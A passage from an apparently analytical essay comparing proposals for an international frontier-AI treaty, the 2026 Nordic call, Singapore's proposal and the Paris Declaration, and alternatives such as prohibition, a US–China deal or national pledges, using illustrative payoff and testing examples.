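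The joint laboratory seems the part governments are least likely to accept, because any company or country whose next model fell in the third tier would have to give up developing it independently. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may need unprecedented cooperation and that many tools for checking compliance are not ready.

Villalobos and Maas would put more duties in the convention itself. They propose a hybrid that is detailed only where states already agree and that lists protocols the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. An existing or new institution would start verifying compliance immediately. If states would not accept that, the convention should at least create a basic verification system, which the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol.

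They also want countries that meet the standards to get better access to markets and to AI's benefits. This idea comes partly from a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Certified countries would then restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified ones. Like the threat to trade under Montreal, this would put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign markets and suppliers. The United States and China could hold out much longer because each has a huge home market.

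The hybrid's weaker part is its assumption about where states already agree. Villalobos and Maas suggest bans on advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse. They point to General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for such a resolution without accepting any ban. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on systems that plan far ahead would affect products in daily use. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but it may be too late to ban this kind of AI before people depend on it.

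There is still a good argument for including many subjects in one treaty. Villalobos and Maas fear that the United States and its allies will otherwise write a treaty on model safety while China and developing countries write another on sharing benefits. A single convention could let each side get what it wants by agreeing to what the other wants. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that countries are more likely to promise to share AI's profits before those profits arrive, and more likely to keep a promise made then.

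### What governments signed in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland issued a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

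Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries had signed by that day, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list, which remained open. Garekar reported that the appeal called for binding government oversight, but the text contains no binding duty and does not mention a treaty.

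Singapore went further on 26 September, when Vivian Balakrishnan, its foreign minister, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He asked for clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and a way to intervene when they go wrong. He also wanted every state, including those without advanced models, to have a meaningful stake. Garekar reported that President Erdoğan of Turkey similarly called for a common legal framework.

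Singapore has not settled what kind of treaty it wants. *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan gave the law of the sea and climate change as examples at the Asia Society in New York. These are nearly opposite models. The 1982 law of the sea convention has 320 articles, requires compulsory procedures for settling many disputes, and took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force. The climate convention left almost all the specifics for later. At the UN, Balakrishnan cited two equally different institutions, the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects nuclear sites.

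The third statement came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

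The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. Other commitments are more tentative. Companies will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can largely keep its current practices. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help.

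Twenty-four countries signed at least one of the two texts, but neither text creates obligations under international law. Singapore's proposal is so far only an idea. Only domestic and European rules, such as California's 2025 law and the EU's AI Act, bind frontier developers.

### The seven features compared

The table groups the Call for Control, Singapore's proposal and the Paris Declaration, because they score the same.

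| Feature | Council of Europe convention | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Villalobos and Maas | The three 2026 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol mandate with a deadline | No, further instruments are optional | Partly: an early safety protocol, no date | Yes, with possible dates | No |
| Tightening without new ratification | No | Possibly, through the council | Partly, for verification | No |
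| No single-state veto | No, every party must accept an amendment | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Market access tied to membership | No | Partly, by denying outsiders computing power | Yes, through compliance with standards | No |
| Payments or shared benefits | No | Yes | Yes | As an aim only |
| Entry threshold with main producers | No, any five that include three members | Not specified | Not specified | No |
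| Cost of exit | Very low | Not specified | Partly, through lost markets and benefits | No |

Neither academic design specifies a voting rule or an entry threshold. The omission is understandable in proposals meant to attract wide support, but these are the two features that decide how much power the United States and China would have. The market and benefit rules in the Villalobos and Maas design could also encourage countries to comply without joining, as some non-parties might have done under the Montreal Protocol's exemption.

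### Three alternatives to a framework convention

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, favours prohibition from the start. In a 2023 paper, he, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed that only a single multinational consortium be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work and share the benefits. The consortium's laboratory resembles the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues want, but their risk tiers would let a company develop a powerful model once assessors judged the risk manageable, while Miotti's ban would apply without waiting for an assessment.

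Prohibition avoids the greatest danger of a thin start, that AI becomes uncontrollable while governments are still negotiating the protocol. It could also be simpler to check, because inspectors would look for any large unauthorised training run instead of scoring each model. But neither the US nor the Chinese government accepts even a slowdown. Supporters can fairly answer that any treaty strong enough to stop dangerous development would meet the same resistance, and that starting with vague duties only postpones that resistance. The ban would also have to cover smaller and smaller training runs as methods improved.

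A second option is a small treaty between the United States and China, possibly with a few other states that have leading developers or make the chips. It would cover almost all frontier training from the start, and it would fit Downs's finding that small, strict agreements tend to be deeper. It could also make each side's duties depend on the other's behaviour. Villalobos and Maas point out that in a framework convention a party owes its duties whatever the others do. Few governments would limit their most capable models on those terms, because they would want the right to lift the limits as soon as they caught their rival cheating.

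The same condition makes a two-state treaty fragile, because one withdrawal ends it. Other countries would also live with the risks without a say. They might refuse to adopt matching rules, which would matter more as training became cheaper and developers elsewhere caught up. The core group proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues is a compromise, since it could start small and admit other countries on the same terms.

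States could instead copy the Paris climate agreement, with each government publishing its own plan for frontier AI and reporting on it regularly. This would suit measures that benefit the country taking them, such as securing model weights against theft. Shared testing tools could also make it easier for other countries to follow later. In a similar arrangement for companies, sixteen developers promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it.

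Pledges would be the easiest of the three to agree on, but they would probably restrain the leading states least. The climate plans show that governments may choose targets they expect to meet anyway. A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, though states could choose a yearly one.

### Whether compatible technical rules can come first

Governments could begin more narrowly than any of these by agreeing on common tests, incident categories and report formats. This is the most concrete part of the Paris Declaration, and its signatories can start without waiting for the United States or China.

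Downs points out that rules which only coordinate behaviour need no penalties, and this is a reason to be cautious. The invented payoffs below show how, for two rival states, a shared test format differs from a limit on capability.

| Rule | Payoff to each if both keep it | Payoff to a state that breaks it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test format | 2 | 0 |
| Limit on capability | 3 | 4 |

A state that abandons the shared format loses 2, so both states would keep using it for years without enforcement. But a state gains 1 by secretly breaking the limit, so perfect compliance with the format would be almost no evidence of whether the same states would comply with the limit.

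Advocates of starting with technical rules can reply that nobody can write a limit without them. Suppose governments ban models that succeed at a dangerous task more than half the time, and one model has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt finds a success rate of 20 per cent and passes the model. Another laboratory allows ten attempts and counts any success, so it finds a rate of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, and fails the model. Until governments agree on a testing method, they could accuse each other of cheating even when both laboratories have tested honestly. Europe's air pollution treaties developed in this order, with a shared monitoring network in place before any binding cuts.

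The two arguments are compatible if breaking the limit carries a penalty. Suppose a state gains 1 by breaking the limit and loses 2 if the others catch it. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.4, so the state still expects to gain by cheating. If shared tests and inspections raise the chance to 60 per cent, the expected penalty is 1.2 and the state expects to lose by cheating. But if there is no penalty, better tests don't change the decision. Common rules are much more useful to governments that are also prepared to punish violations, and none of the 2026 statements contains a penalty.

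Some measures described as technical involve competing interests as well as coordination. A company that reports an embarrassing incident may lose customers, and one that admits outside evaluators risks exposing its secrets. Governments will also prefer tests that their own companies are likely to pass. If states kept their commitments on such measures even when doing so harmed their interests, that would be better evidence of their willingness to accept limits than agreement on a file format.

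The other worry is that an easy agreement uses up the political will for a hard one. Leaders can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite the new framework when they oppose legislation. Villalobos and Maas warn that a weak convention could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. The tobacco parties' choice of guidelines on cross-border advertising over the protocol they had considered is a possible example, though this is hard to prove because many of those governments may never have wanted the protocol.

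Air pollution is a counterexample, but the monitoring there both standardised reports and showed governments the harm to their own territory. Shared AI tests could have a similar effect if they convinced a government that its own companies' models endangered its people. Tests that only made reports easier to compare would have much less effect. Governments could also reduce the risk of stopping at the easy stage by setting a date to negotiate limits, but the Paris signatories set no date even for deciding whether they need a cooperation mechanism on incidents.
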